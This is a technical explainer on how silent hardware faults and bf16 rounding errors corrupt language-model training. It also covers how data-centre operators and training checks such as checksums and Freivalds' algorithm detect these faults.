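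Finally, Ma and colleagues trained for 2,500 steps without resets. The loss on every faulty node stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy node, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy node's. One node made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors millions of times as often as others. The researchers conclude that the hardware error starts the drift, and the shape of the loss surface then drives the slightly different runs further apart.

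A numerical error can change a model's weights without making the model worse. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of reading questions, changing the order of the data on a healthy node changed 6.7% of the model's answers. Training on most of the faulty nodes changed no more answers than that and gave similar accuracy. But the loss spiked on three faulty nodes. It recovered on two of them. On the third, it spiked near the end of the run, and the final model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on the healthy node.

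The pretraining runs also ended soon after warm-up, the first 2,000 steps, when the learning rate gradually rises. They show that errors can stay invisible in the loss for that long, but not how the drift would affect a full run.

Later experiments on 12 faulty nodes tested when the loss does get worse. Each node trained the same model for 5,000 steps with several learning rates and several values of β₂, which controls how slowly Adam's running average of squared gradients changes.

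| Learning rate | β₂ | Worst final loss, relative to a healthy node | Nodes more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | one run diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | +3.08% | 6 |

The same hardware faults did little harm in stable runs and much more in unstable ones. The highest learning rate gave the lowest loss on the healthy node, so a developer who tunes for low loss may choose a setting where errors do more harm.

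The stage of training also mattered. When the nodes continued from a healthy checkpoint saved after warm-up, the gap at the highest learning rate was at most 0.05%. Under another setting, five nodes did worse by up to 1.21%, although the healthy node's run was stable over the same period. The faults evidently do more damage in some regions of the loss surface than in others.

Larger models mostly ended within 0.13% of the healthy result. The exception was the widest model, which produced NaN on a node that had made no errors with the default model. Heavier use of the chip may have triggered the fault. Skipping the steps that contained NaN didn't stop the run from diverging after 1,500 steps.

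### Faults injected at chosen points

Researchers can't choose where a faulty chip makes an error. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) instead injected faults by flipping single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications during training. They trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters in bf16, each on one GPU.

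In the smallest model, bit flips in the exponent, which can multiply a number by an enormous factor, measurably changed the evaluation loss over 1,000 steps, but flips in the sign or significant digits did not. Faults that did not measurably change the loss still moved the weights away from those of the fault-free run.

Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief spikes, while faults in the backward pass did more lasting harm. The gradient norm, normally about 2, rose to as much as 10¹⁹ and in a few cases to infinity.

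Adam's formula shows how long the damage from one bad gradient can last. Leaving out small corrections, Adam changes each weight by

η·m/√v,

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. In these experiments, each step gave the new gradient a share of 10% in m and 0.1% in v. A single huge gradient G therefore makes m about 0.1G and √v about 0.032G, and the weight moves by about 3.2η, however large G is. As m fades over the following steps, the weight moves by about 32η in total, while an ordinary step is usually no larger than η. Meanwhile v shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so it suppresses correct updates to that weight long afterwards.

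Most training programs limit the damage by clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient made v infinite and stopped the affected weights from changing. Training continued when clipping was used, though the loss still rose for a while after many of the faults. But if the gradient's length is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, so the program discards the gradient from the entire batch and moves the weights using only past gradients.

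The effect on loss depended heavily on how often faults occurred. Without faults, the 60-million-parameter model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. A fault in one backward kernel every thousand steps, on average, did not change the loss. The loss rose to 4.33 with a fault every hundred steps, 4.77 with one every ten, and 7.38 with one at every step. Altenbernd and colleagues attribute the jump to the lack of clean steps in which the optimiser could recover.

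Their detector monitors the size of the weight updates. At each step, it finds the group of weights with the largest root-mean-square update, R. It raises an alarm if

|change in R| > μ / (α√ΔG),

where μ is the average change in R during warm-up, ΔG is the rise in the gradient's length since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05 and a rise of 1 in the gradient's length, R has to jump by 20 times its usual change. With a rise of 100, twice the usual change is enough. An infinite or undefined gradient length always raises an alarm. The program then computes the step again before continuing.

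The researchers tested this over 10,000 steps, with faults starting about once every 100 steps and lasting up to five steps each.

| | 60M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss without faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| With faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| With faults, detector and recomputation | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Extra time per step for detection | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The recovery looks complete, but the test favoured the detector because the researchers chose kernels and bits with pronounced effects and switched the fault off during recomputation.

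In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same detector on two other models with different faults, and it recovered less. When each fault corrupted only ten values, the detector reduced the excess in the final loss by 37% on one model and 40% on the other. It increased the running time by 11% to 12%. Faults of 100,000 values made training fail outright without the detector, but with it the final loss was only about 0.005 too high.

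### When correct rounding ruins a run

The wrong values in these experiments came from faulty or deliberately disturbed hardware. Software can cause similar failures even when every operation rounds correctly. The best-studied example involves the FlashAttention kernels.

For each token, or piece of text, attention compares its query vector with the key vectors of that token and earlier ones. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the same tokens' value vectors.

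For more than two years, developers had reported that training the small language model GPT-2 with FlashAttention in bf16 went well for several thousand steps before the loss exploded. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure, using the same recorded sequence of batches in every rerun. They then replaced parts of the calculation one at a time. The explosion was prevented by using standard attention in only the second layer, and also by computing the attention output in fp32 while leaving everything else in bf16.

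They traced the failure through four steps:

1. **Tied scores.** When several scores in a row tie for the largest, Softmax's usual subtraction of the maximum leaves several weights equal to exactly 1 before normalisation, and the kernel adds the corresponding values at full size.
2. **One-sided rounding.** In some positions of the value vectors, nearly all the numbers were negative. Adding two negative bf16 numbers with the same exponent gives either a bf16 number or a result exactly halfway between two. Small negative terms elsewhere in the sum push the halfway results just past the midpoint, so they round to the more negative neighbour. In one example, the exact sum was −4.7040, just past the midpoint of −4.7031 between −4.6875 and −4.71875, and became −4.71875.
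3. **A biased gradient.** The backward pass multiplies each output number by its gradient and adds up the products to get a correction term, δ. The gradients in the affected positions also tended to be negative, so the errors in δ tended to be positive.
4. **A shared direction.** Each token's error in δ adds a multiple of a certain matrix to the error in the gradient of the query weights. These matrices were similar for different tokens and different steps, so the errors pushed the weights in much the same direction each time.

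The total error in δ kept rising over the 100 steps that Qiu and Yao examined before the failure. The affected weights grew abnormally large, and the loss eventually exploded. This is the biased case of the simple model, with feedback added.

Their fix changes the number the kernel subtracts when scores tie, so that no weight equals exactly 1. This doesn't change Softmax in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 it kept GPT-2 stable for 600,000 steps, which is strong evidence for their explanation in that model. The kernel had followed the intended rounding rules throughout, so a test that only limits the size of rounding errors, such as Shi's numoracle, would presumably have accepted its outputs.

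A newer case shows that preventing the explosion doesn't always correct the gradients. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3. Training looked healthy for the first 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold and the loss ended 0.2 too high, although no NaNs appeared. A loss 0.2 higher means the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average.

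The researchers froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the backward pass of attention in fp32 for only two of its 24 layers. The forward results stayed bitwise identical, but the gradient norm fell more than a hundredfold, so nearly all of the original gradient had been numerical error.

One cause was a known shortcut in the forward pass that combines two operations and rounds only once. Fixing it stopped the explosion, but a second cause remained in the backward pass. For each query, the gradients of the scores must sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every key does not change the query's gradient. FlashAttention-3 rounds the score gradients to bf16 before multiplying them by the keys, and the rounded numbers no longer sum to exactly zero.

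Rounding score gradients to bf16 can cause a large error in the query's gradient. Suppose four keys all have 65,536 as their first coordinate, and the score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. These add up to zero, so the first coordinate of the query's gradient should be zero. In bf16, 1 + 3/1024 rounds to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. Multiplying this by 65,536 and by the usual attention scale, here 1/8, gives −24 for that coordinate.

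Chen and colleagues developed GProj, which restores the zero sum after rounding and makes a training step take 4.7% longer. They trained the model from scratch with each version of attention. The gradient errors below come from a separate test on inputs saved from the original FlashAttention-3 run.

| Version | Median error in the query gradient | Final training loss | Did the gradient's length exceed 10? |
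|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | 1.866 | Yes, after 29.9 billion tokens |
| Forward pass repaired | 219% | 1.679 | No |
| GProj | 0.34% | 1.665 | No |
| fp32 attention | 0.38% | 1.665 | No |

Wrong gradients changed the weights in ways that made the queries and keys larger, and the larger keys magnified the next errors. On inputs saved from the healthy runs, FlashAttention-3 was as accurate as another widely used bf16 kernel. A developer who tests an attention kernel only on random inputs or an early checkpoint could therefore miss the problem, so it makes sense to test on inputs saved late in training as well.

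The comparison covers one model and one random seed, so the final losses may differ with other models or seeds. Qiu and Yao's released fix also did not work in this setup. Training stalled within the first few billion tokens because the fix shifted some scores so far that their exponentials were too small to use.

### What the loss curve can and can't reveal

The loss curve is a good way to detect large, sudden errors. It exposed the exploding GPT-2 runs and the node that ruined its fine-tuned model. But a spike doesn't identify the cause, because unusual data or a high learning rate can produce one on healthy hardware with correct code.

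The size of a spike in the loss is also a poor guide to the lasting damage. Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of two small language models and compared the largest immediate change in the loss with the change left at the end. Faults in the value vectors and feed-forward layers caused large disturbances that mostly faded, while those in the queries and keys hardly moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. Softmax dampens the immediate effect of these query and key faults, but they still change which tokens the model attends to, which affects later updates.

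The researchers also tested an alarm based on loss spikes. They injected 813 faults, each corrupting ten values, over about 800 steps. The final loss of a 1-billion-parameter model was 0.0172 too high both with and without the alarm. On a second model, the alarm reduced the excess only from 0.0230 to 0.0217. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, the alarm prevented complete failure, but the final loss was still about 0.12 too high on both models.

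A steady error can be even harder to see, because it may not cause a spike. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, models trained with faults ended at the loss that healthy models had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Someone without a healthy run for comparison might think the model was just learning slowly. The error in the repaired version of FlashAttention-3 was even less visible. The loss curve was smooth and the gradients were small, and only comparison with the matching fp32 run showed that the final loss was 0.014 too high.

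Such a comparison run requires training the model twice, and fp32 attention made each step take a third longer in Chen and colleagues' fastest version and about three times as long in a simpler one. Recomputing the gradients of a few layers from a saved checkpoint takes much less compute, and in their case it exposed the error directly. The loss curve should therefore be the last check, and a smooth one is weak evidence that the arithmetic is right.

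### Errors at every step on every machine

The hardware results may understate the harm from faulty code. Suppose 1,000 machines each compute a gradient and the program averages them. An error e on one machine changes the average by e/1,000. Independent random errors of size e on all the machines change it by about e/32, because they partly cancel. If all the machines run the same faulty kernel and it shifts every gradient by e in the same direction, the average is wrong by the full e. The faulty-chip experiments above used a single GPU, a handful of GPUs or a single node for each run, so they don't measure this difference.

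Hardware faults also tend to be intermittent, which gives the optimiser time to recover. When faults occurred at every step, it had no such time, and the loss was 7.38. But those faults changed exponents, while a kernel that rounds too early may be off by less than 1%. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulates thousands of permanent GPU defects during language-model training, in fp16, bf16 and FP8, and these are more like recurring code errors. But even a permanent defect normally affects one chip rather than the whole fleet.

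Alarms based on sudden change can also miss errors that are present from the first step. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector uses measurements from warm-up to define what is normal, so if the code is wrong from the start, those measurements already include the error. If the detector does raise an alarm, recomputing the step with the same code will usually give the same wrong answer.

In other cases the hardware results may overstate the harm, because training can adapt to a consistent error. A kernel that doubles every gradient has little effect under Adam, since m and √v both double and the factor cancels. If a forward kernel uses a slightly wrong activation function and the backward kernel correctly computes that function's gradient, the model can learn weights that suit it. The error may then appear only when another program runs the trained model with the correct activation function.

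## How do data-centre operators find chips that silently miscompute?

Data-centre operators find faulty chips mainly by running calculations with known answers, or by noticing that programs fail unusually often on one machine. Ma and colleagues knew which machines to distrust because the faulty nodes they trained on had failed a cloud provider's stress tests, but operators of an ordinary data centre don't start with such a list.

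### How a faulty chip passes its factory tests

Manufacturers test chips in two ways. Scan tests use dedicated circuits inside the chip to load patterns of ones and zeros into its logic and read back the results. System-level tests run programs and check their output. The Google paper *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical. That leaves little time to try many different values, let alone repeat the tests at every permitted voltage, clock speed and temperature.

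Some defects show up in only part of that range. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) uses simple multiplications to illustrate what Meta observed. A faulty processor might multiply 3 by 5 correctly but return 10 for 3 times 4, or get 3 times 5 right in one data centre and wrong in another with different conditions. In a real case at Meta, a processor returned 0 for 1.1 to the power 53, which is about 156.24, and a database lost rows as a result.

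GPU faults can be just as selective. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which ByteDance engineers ran matrix multiplications in several number formats on four defective GPUs. All four gave correct results in bf16 and fp16 on their matrix units, so a test limited to those formats on those units would have missed the faults. One GPU failed only in fp32, another only in fp64, and the other two in four formats each.

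Even the right calculation may not trigger the fault every time. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also from ByteDance, reports training a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to be faulty. The loss diverged in only one run.

Other chips pass the factory tests because they become faulty later. Dixit and colleagues repeated the same calculation on one device every day for six months before the device first failed. Among the faulty GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tracked, 25% produced their first detected error before deployment and 40% about a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggests that sustained heavy use gradually changed the circuits' resistance. However, some of these faults may have begun well before anyone detected them.

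Radiation can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, but these errors don't normally recur on the same device. Lei and colleagues could reproduce the fault on every GPU where they detected an incident.

Chips could in principle catch their own arithmetic errors. Memory often stores extra bits that reveal a changed value, but no general check for arithmetic adds as little overhead. Duplicating a circuit and comparing the two results more than doubles the circuit's area and energy use.

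Manufacturers also learn little from the defective chips that get past their tests. Google sends back fewer than 10% of the defective chips it finds, choosing those that seem most worth investigating. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of these. Another 29% failed tests they had previously passed, which suggests they had deteriorated. Only 18% led to a new test that would catch similar defects. Another 10% exposed gaps in testing that the manufacturers had not yet managed to close, and 7% were damaged in transit.

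### What the fleet-wide rates count

Meta and Google each published a report on silently miscomputing chips in 2021. Google's report, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), called the faulty processor cores "mercurial". (A core is one of several processors on the same chip.) Neither company disclosed exactly how common the faults were. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave a precise rate for Alibaba Cloud, from tests of more than a million CPUs over 32 months. In a July 2025 account of its AI hardware, Meta put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices.

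| Report | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2021 | Hundreds among hundreds of thousands of machines | CPUs that tests caught making silent errors |
| Google, 2021 | A few per several thousand machines | Faulty cores |
| Alibaba, 2023 | 3.61 per 10,000 CPUs | CPUs that failed tests, with the fault confirmed by the manufacturer |
| Google, 2025 | About 1,000 per million chips | Chips that gave silent errors in extensive testing |
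| Meta, 2025 | About 1 per 1,000 devices | Devices with a silent fault |

Alibaba's rate is roughly a third of the two from 2025, but rates vary widely between chip designs within a fleet. They ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across Alibaba's nine processor designs, and from 3.18 to 18.57 per 10,000 across Google's eleven platforms. Newer designs did not consistently have lower rates in either fleet.

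All these rates also depend on how good the tests are, because a faulty chip that passes every test counts as healthy. Mitra and colleagues therefore treat their platform figures as a lower bound. They estimate that factory tests missed defects in about 5,000 chips per million, including defects that cause crashes, while the industry expects 100 to 500.

Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Veritas* that the rate of one in a thousand refers to defective chips, not wrong calculations, and that no public data show how often programs in large fleets return corrupted results. Mitra and colleagues supply some of the missing data. They added checks to thousands of training jobs and found that the median defective accelerator returned 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours (45 days). If errors occurred randomly at that rate,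 a one-hour test would catch the chip about once in a thousand attempts.

Individual chips can be far from this median. When Zheng and colleagues reran the workloads that had exposed their faulty GPUs, some GPUs failed every time and others failed about once in 100 million runs.

Meta's Llama 3 training job in 2024 stopped 466 times over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports that 419 of these interruptions were unexpected and that hardware caused 78% of those. Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption.

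At one fault per thousand devices, 16,000 GPUs would include about 16 faulty ones. This is consistent with the six interruptions, because one faulty GPU can stop a job several times and another may never stop it. The six include only interruptions that someone traced to silent corruption, not errors that reached the weights without interrupting the run.

### Testing machines during maintenance and during work

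Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines that are already out of service for a firmware upgrade, a new operating system or a repair. It runs calculations with known answers and quarantines any machine that gets one wrong. The tests can last minutes and use the processor heavily, since no live work is running. But a machine isn't tested until its next maintenance, and some machines get much more testing than others.

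Ripple runs tests for a fraction of a second at a time on machines that are doing live work. This allows much more frequent testing of the fleet, but the tests must be short and light enough not to slow that work noticeably. Meta's engineers measured the slowdown for each type of workload before deploying Ripple widely. They also had to adapt the tests and give up some coverage.

Dixit and colleagues compared the two methods on a large subset of faults from one family of CPU defects.

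| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detected faults it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only it finds | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |
| Number of tests | 68 million over its lifetime | 2.5 billion a month |
| Testing time | 4 billion machine-seconds over its lifetime | 100 million machine-seconds a month |

Only Ripple's short tests caught 7% of the faults, so long tests can't fully replace them. Some faults appear only when the processor switches frequently between test instructions and other work, which a long uninterrupted test doesn't reproduce. Meta (2022) described the last 30% of faults as detectable only with maintenance-time testing, but the paper's figures divide that 30% between maintenance-time testing and Ripple.

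Of the detected faults, 70% can be found by both methods, 23% are unique to Fleetscanner and 7% are unique to Ripple. These percentages leave out faults that neither method found. The researchers also note that the split varies with the type of defect, so these figures may not carry over to GPUs.

The two methods use similar amounts of testing time. Fleetscanner's 4 billion machine-seconds, spread over roughly three years, come to about 110 million a month, close to Ripple's 100 million. The average Fleetscanner test lasts about a minute and the average Ripple test 0.04 seconds. The more important difference is that a machine can do useful work during a Ripple test but not during a Fleetscanner test.

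Fleetscanner has become faster since that comparison. It took five to six months to cover the whole fleet in 2022, but Meta reported in July 2025 that it takes 45 to 60 days. Ripple covers the fleet in days.

### Inferring a fault from software failures

Meta's third method, Hardware Sentinel, looks for cores with unusually many exceptions, the errors that the operating system records when a program does something invalid. A chip that silently miscomputes may also crash programs, for example when a program uses a wrong result as a memory address. The method runs no tests and uses records that the machines already produce, so it takes no machine time away from other work.

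Meta reported in July 2025 that Hardware Sentinel outperforms testing-based methods by 41%, but didn't define the measure, which could be the number of faulty machines found or something else. Meta also didn't report what share of faults only Hardware Sentinel finds. Detection has no fixed schedule, because Hardware Sentinel can't identify a fault until enough programs have failed.

Mitra and colleagues describe a similar method at Google in more detail. A typical rule for suspecting a core has these conditions, all within 30 days:

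- at least five crashes of the operating system's kernel (its central program, unrelated to GPU kernels);
- at least 80% of the machine's kernel crashes on the same physical core;
- crashes in at least three different functions.

The second condition works because a hardware defect usually affects one small area of a chip. If a machine with 32 cores crashed six times, and each crash were equally likely to happen on any core, the chance of at least five on the same core would be about 1 in 180,000. The third condition helps exclude software bugs, which tend to crash the same function repeatedly.

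Google then ran extensive tests on the CPUs the rule had identified. More than 70% of the suspected cores produced silent errors, and fewer than 10% were false alarms. The remaining cases needed further investigation by hand.

On one of Google's widely deployed server platforms, this kind of evidence found more defective machines than testing did. Each row below counts only machines that the methods in the rows above it missed.

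| How Google found the defective machine | Share |
|---|---|
| A few days of testing after installation, before any work | 12% |
| Tests during idle time, maintenance or repair | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks that engineers had built into important services | 10% |

At Alibaba, 90% of the faulty CPUs failed a test before they entered production, but this figure is not directly comparable with Google's 12%. Alibaba's figure includes tests at three stages, from delivery by the factory to the installation of a new system, while Google's covers only a few days after installation. Google also included defects that cause crashes rather than silent errors. Alibaba's rates leave out any faulty chip that passed every test, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found some faults that their 633 tests could not detect.

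Methods based on crashes can miss a chip that returns slightly wrong numbers, because it may never cause a crash. One of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied had average errors below 0.001. They compared their defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in memory-error counts, clock speeds or temperatures that could have revealed the faults. When they applied Hardware Sentinel's method to GPU training, it found only 17.5% of the confirmed defective GPUs. Meta developed the method for a different setting, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works on CPUs.

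### How well do vendor diagnostics work on GPUs?

Chip vendors supply test programs that operators can run on idle GPUs. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier ByteDance account in which such diagnostics found about 70% of faulty machines. In their own experiment, the diagnostics found only 2 of 8. Each run took hours, and they report that identifying a single faulty GPU took more than eight hours.

How the machines were selected probably explains most of the gap. ByteDance had tested all its GPUs before using them for training, and the eight machines had passed. Their faults were discovered only because they produced errors during real training jobs. The experiment therefore measured how well the diagnostics find faults that similar tests had missed.

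Suppose 100 GPUs are faulty and a diagnostic finds 70 of them. The other 30 go into service. A second run should find about 70% of those, or 21, if the diagnostic missed them by chance, but it will find none if the diagnostic never runs the calculation that triggers their faults.

The result of 2 in 8 lies between these extremes. If each fault independently had a 70% chance of being found, a result that low would occur only about 1% of the time. Eight machines are too few for a precise estimate, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. Some of the faults may also have developed after the first screening, in which case the original tests could not have detected them.

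Zheng and colleagues report a similarly low figure for vendor tools, which found 30% of the defective GPUs that the researchers' own system had confirmed. GPU-Burn, a popular stress test, found 20%. Their sample has a similar bias. Of the first 23 GPUs they studied, 13 were found because they disrupted training and the other ten because they failed tests that used real training workloads. Any faulty GPUs that the vendor's tools had already removed would have been missing from the sample.

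A fault can also disappear temporarily. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU in which the vendor's diagnostic found a memory fault. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted a training job again, and the diagnostic reported the same fault.

### How long a faulty chip stays in service

Even if a test catches every fault, a chip that becomes faulty between tests stays in service until the next test. If an operator tests every machine once every 60 days and faults begin at random times, a faulty chip runs for an average of 30 days before the operator discovers it.

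Now suppose each test has a probability p = 0.7 of finding the fault, regardless of earlier results. The chip will pass an average of (1 − p)/p, or 0.43, tests before it fails one, and each pass gives it another 60 days:

average exposure = 60/2 + 60 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 56 days.

The imperfect test therefore almost doubles the exposure, to about 56 days, slightly longer than the 54-day Llama 3 run. About 9% of newly faulty chips would pass two tests in a row. At the median error rate Google measured, an accelerator running continuously for 56 days would return about 1.2 wrong outputs, but a worse chip could return many thousands.

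Uneven testing lengthens the wait further, because a new fault is more likely to appear during a long gap between tests than a short one. If the gaps alternate between 30 and 90 days, they still average 60, but even a perfect test leaves a faulty chip in service for an average of 37.5 days. This matters for Fleetscanner, whose test schedule depends on when machines need maintenance.

The calculation changes much more if the same 30% of faults escape every time. The test then finds 70% of the faulty chips after an average of 30 days and never finds the rest. If those remain in service for a year after the fault appears, the average exposure is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 365, or about 131 days. The two assumptions also favour different improvements:

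| Testing schedule | Average exposure if every test has a fresh chance | Average exposure if the same faults always escape |
|---|---|---|
| Every 60 days, finds 70% | 56 days | 131 days |
| Every 30 days, finds 70% | 28 days | 120 days |
| Every 60 days, finds 90% | 37 days | 64 days |

Testing twice as often halves the time a faulty chip goes undetected if each test has an independent chance of catching the fault, but it barely helps if the tests always miss the same faults. In that case, the operator needs tests that trigger more kinds of fault. ByteDance's results suggest that many GPU faults are closer to this second case, which is a good reason to use the training job's own calculations as a test.

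## How are wrong results caught while a model is training?

Engineers can check a training job's arithmetic with algebraic checksums or with replay. Algebraic checksums are pairs of sums that must agree if the arithmetic was correct. Replay runs the same computation again and compares the results. Replaying everything would double the computation needed for training, so engineers use checksums, which take little computation, to decide what to replay, or wait for a warning sign such as a jump in the loss.

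### Checking a matrix multiplication with sums

If C = AB, the sum of row i of C is

Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ = Σⱼ Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ(Σⱼ Bₖⱼ).

The last expression needs only the row sums of B. With 1 standing for a column of ones, the same identity for every row at once is

(AB)1 = A(B1).

The left side sums each row of the product C. The right side sums each row of B and multiplies A by the resulting column, which gives the same numbers without using C.

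Suppose A has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). Their product C has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). The rows of B add up to −5 and 7, and multiplying A by these gives 2·(−5) + 3·7 = 11 and 3·(−5) + 4·7 = 13, which are the row sums of C. If a faulty chip returns 9 instead of 7, the second row adds up to 15 instead of 13, so the check fails. By the same method, the columns should add up to 12 and 12, but they add up to 14 and 12. The wrong entry is therefore in the second row and first column, and it is 2 too large.

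Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, while the row check takes about 4n²: n² to sum each row of B, 2n² to multiply A by the result, and n² to sum each row of C. For n = 4,096, the check takes 67 million operations, or 0.05% of the 137 billion needed for the multiplication.

The saving in time is smaller, because the GPU has to read large matrices from memory to do very little arithmetic on them. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) timed a more elaborate check of this kind on an H100. The check took 0.78 to 3.06 milliseconds, and the multiplications it checked took 0.35 to 12.47 milliseconds.

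Plain sums also miss errors that cancel. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) shows this with the matrices above. If a memory fault swaps the two columns of C, its rows become (6, 5) and (6, 7). The rows still add up to 11 and 13, and the columns to 12 and 12, so both checks pass.

Freivalds' algorithm deals with this by replacing the column of ones with a random column w, whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and testing whether Cw = A(Bw). With w = (1, 0), Cw is (6, 6) for the swapped matrix, while A(Bw) is (5, 7).

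The algorithm misses a wrong product at most half the time. If the product is wrong, D = C − AB has at least one nonzero entry Dᵢⱼ. Entry i of Dw equals Dᵢⱼwⱼ plus terms that don't involve wⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of wⱼ can make the total zero. Repeating the test with k independent random columns reduces the chance of a miss to at most 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million after 20 tries.

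Ji and colleagues instead draw the entries of w from a normal distribution, and prove that this makes the chance of a miss zero in exact arithmetic. With rounding, however, the test has to ignore small mismatches, so it can miss an error that is multiplied by a weight close to zero. If a single entry of the result is wrong by ten times the largest mismatch the test ignores, this happens in about 8% of draws.

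Setting each entry of w to +1 or −1 at random is a good compromise. A single error then always appears at its full size, and each random draw has at least an even chance of exposing errors that would cancel in a plain sum. Napolean and colleagues use random signs in their check.

### Why the check has to come before rounding

The two sides of the checksum differ slightly even on a healthy chip, because they add numbers in different orders. The usual tolerance for this difference comes from the worst-case rounding bound, which gives no usable limit for sums of 4,096 products in bf16.

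In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) instead measured the differences over 20,000 bf16 multiplications on a healthy GPU and used them to estimate a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped single bits in the finished products.

| Part of the number changed | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Upper exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
| Lower exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
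| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper significant digits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest three significant digits | 0 of 200 |

The check caught 76% of the exponent errors, short of the 90% target Khosla set before collecting data. It never caught a change in the lowest digits, even when Khosla flipped four bits at once. These changes altered values by 0.4% to 3%, more than many of the errors a badly written kernel might produce. Khosla measured this tolerance on one GPU model and for one matrix size, so it would need to be measured again on other GPUs or for other sizes.

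Khosla also found a bug in the analysis code. Some faults made the difference between the sums infinite or undefined. Comparing such a value with the tolerance returned "false", so the code counted some of the largest errors as misses. This lowered some detection rates by up to 14 percentage points.

Most of the insensitivity comes from storing C in bf16. Suppose a row has 4,096 outputs between 1 and 2, where neighbouring bf16 values are 1/128 apart. Rounding changes each output by about 0.002, so the rounding errors in the row typically add up to about 0.14. An error of 0.1 in one output would be indistinguishable from this rounding error. But the kernel usually has a much more accurate value for each output in its fp32 accumulator just before rounding and storing it.

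*V-ABFT* (2026) reports that checking inside the kernel, before this rounding, can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. That requires changing the kernel, which developers can't do with a vendor's closed library. Napolean and colleagues instead get C from the library in fp32, check it, and then round it. They estimate that the extra memory traffic makes a multiplication on an H100 take about 11% longer when each output is a sum of 4,096 products.

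They also show that flipping bits in a product after it has been computed makes detection look too easy. When they injected faults into the accumulator during the calculation, the errors were often only 2% to 9% the size of a typical output, because later additions masked the flipped bit. Their method for locating and repairing errors corrected only 55% of these at first, but it corrected all of them after they adjusted it for smaller errors.

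Even in fp32, a tolerance loose enough to avoid false alarms can cause the check to miss most errors. When Ma and colleagues ran fp32 checksums on their 15 faulty nodes, only one node triggered an alarm. They attribute this to the errors being small relative to the whole matrix, which kept them within the tolerance for legitimate rounding. A tighter tolerance would catch more errors, but it would also raise false alarms that another check would have to filter out.

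### A check for attention

Attention needs its own check because fast kernels such as FlashAttention never store the full matrix of attention weights. Lei and colleagues found a check that uses only the gradients going into and out of the backward pass.

Let P be the matrix of attention weights, with one row for each token, and let V be the matrix of value vectors. The output is O = PV. If dO is the gradient of the loss with respect to O, then the usual rule for the backward pass gives the gradient with respect to V:

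dV = PᵀdO.

Softmax makes each row of P add up to 1, so each column of Pᵀ also adds up to 1. In symbols, 1ᵀPᵀ = 1ᵀ, where 1ᵀ is a row of ones. Multiplying both sides of the gradient formula by 1ᵀ gives

1ᵀdV = 1ᵀPᵀdO = 1ᵀdO.

The column sums of dV must therefore equal those of dO. For example, suppose two tokens have attention weights (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and the single column of dO is (2, 4). Then dV is (1·2 + 0.25·4, 0·2 + 0.75·4), or (3, 3), and the columns of dV and dO both add up to 6. If an error changes 0.75 to 0.5, dV becomes (3, 2), which adds up to 5.

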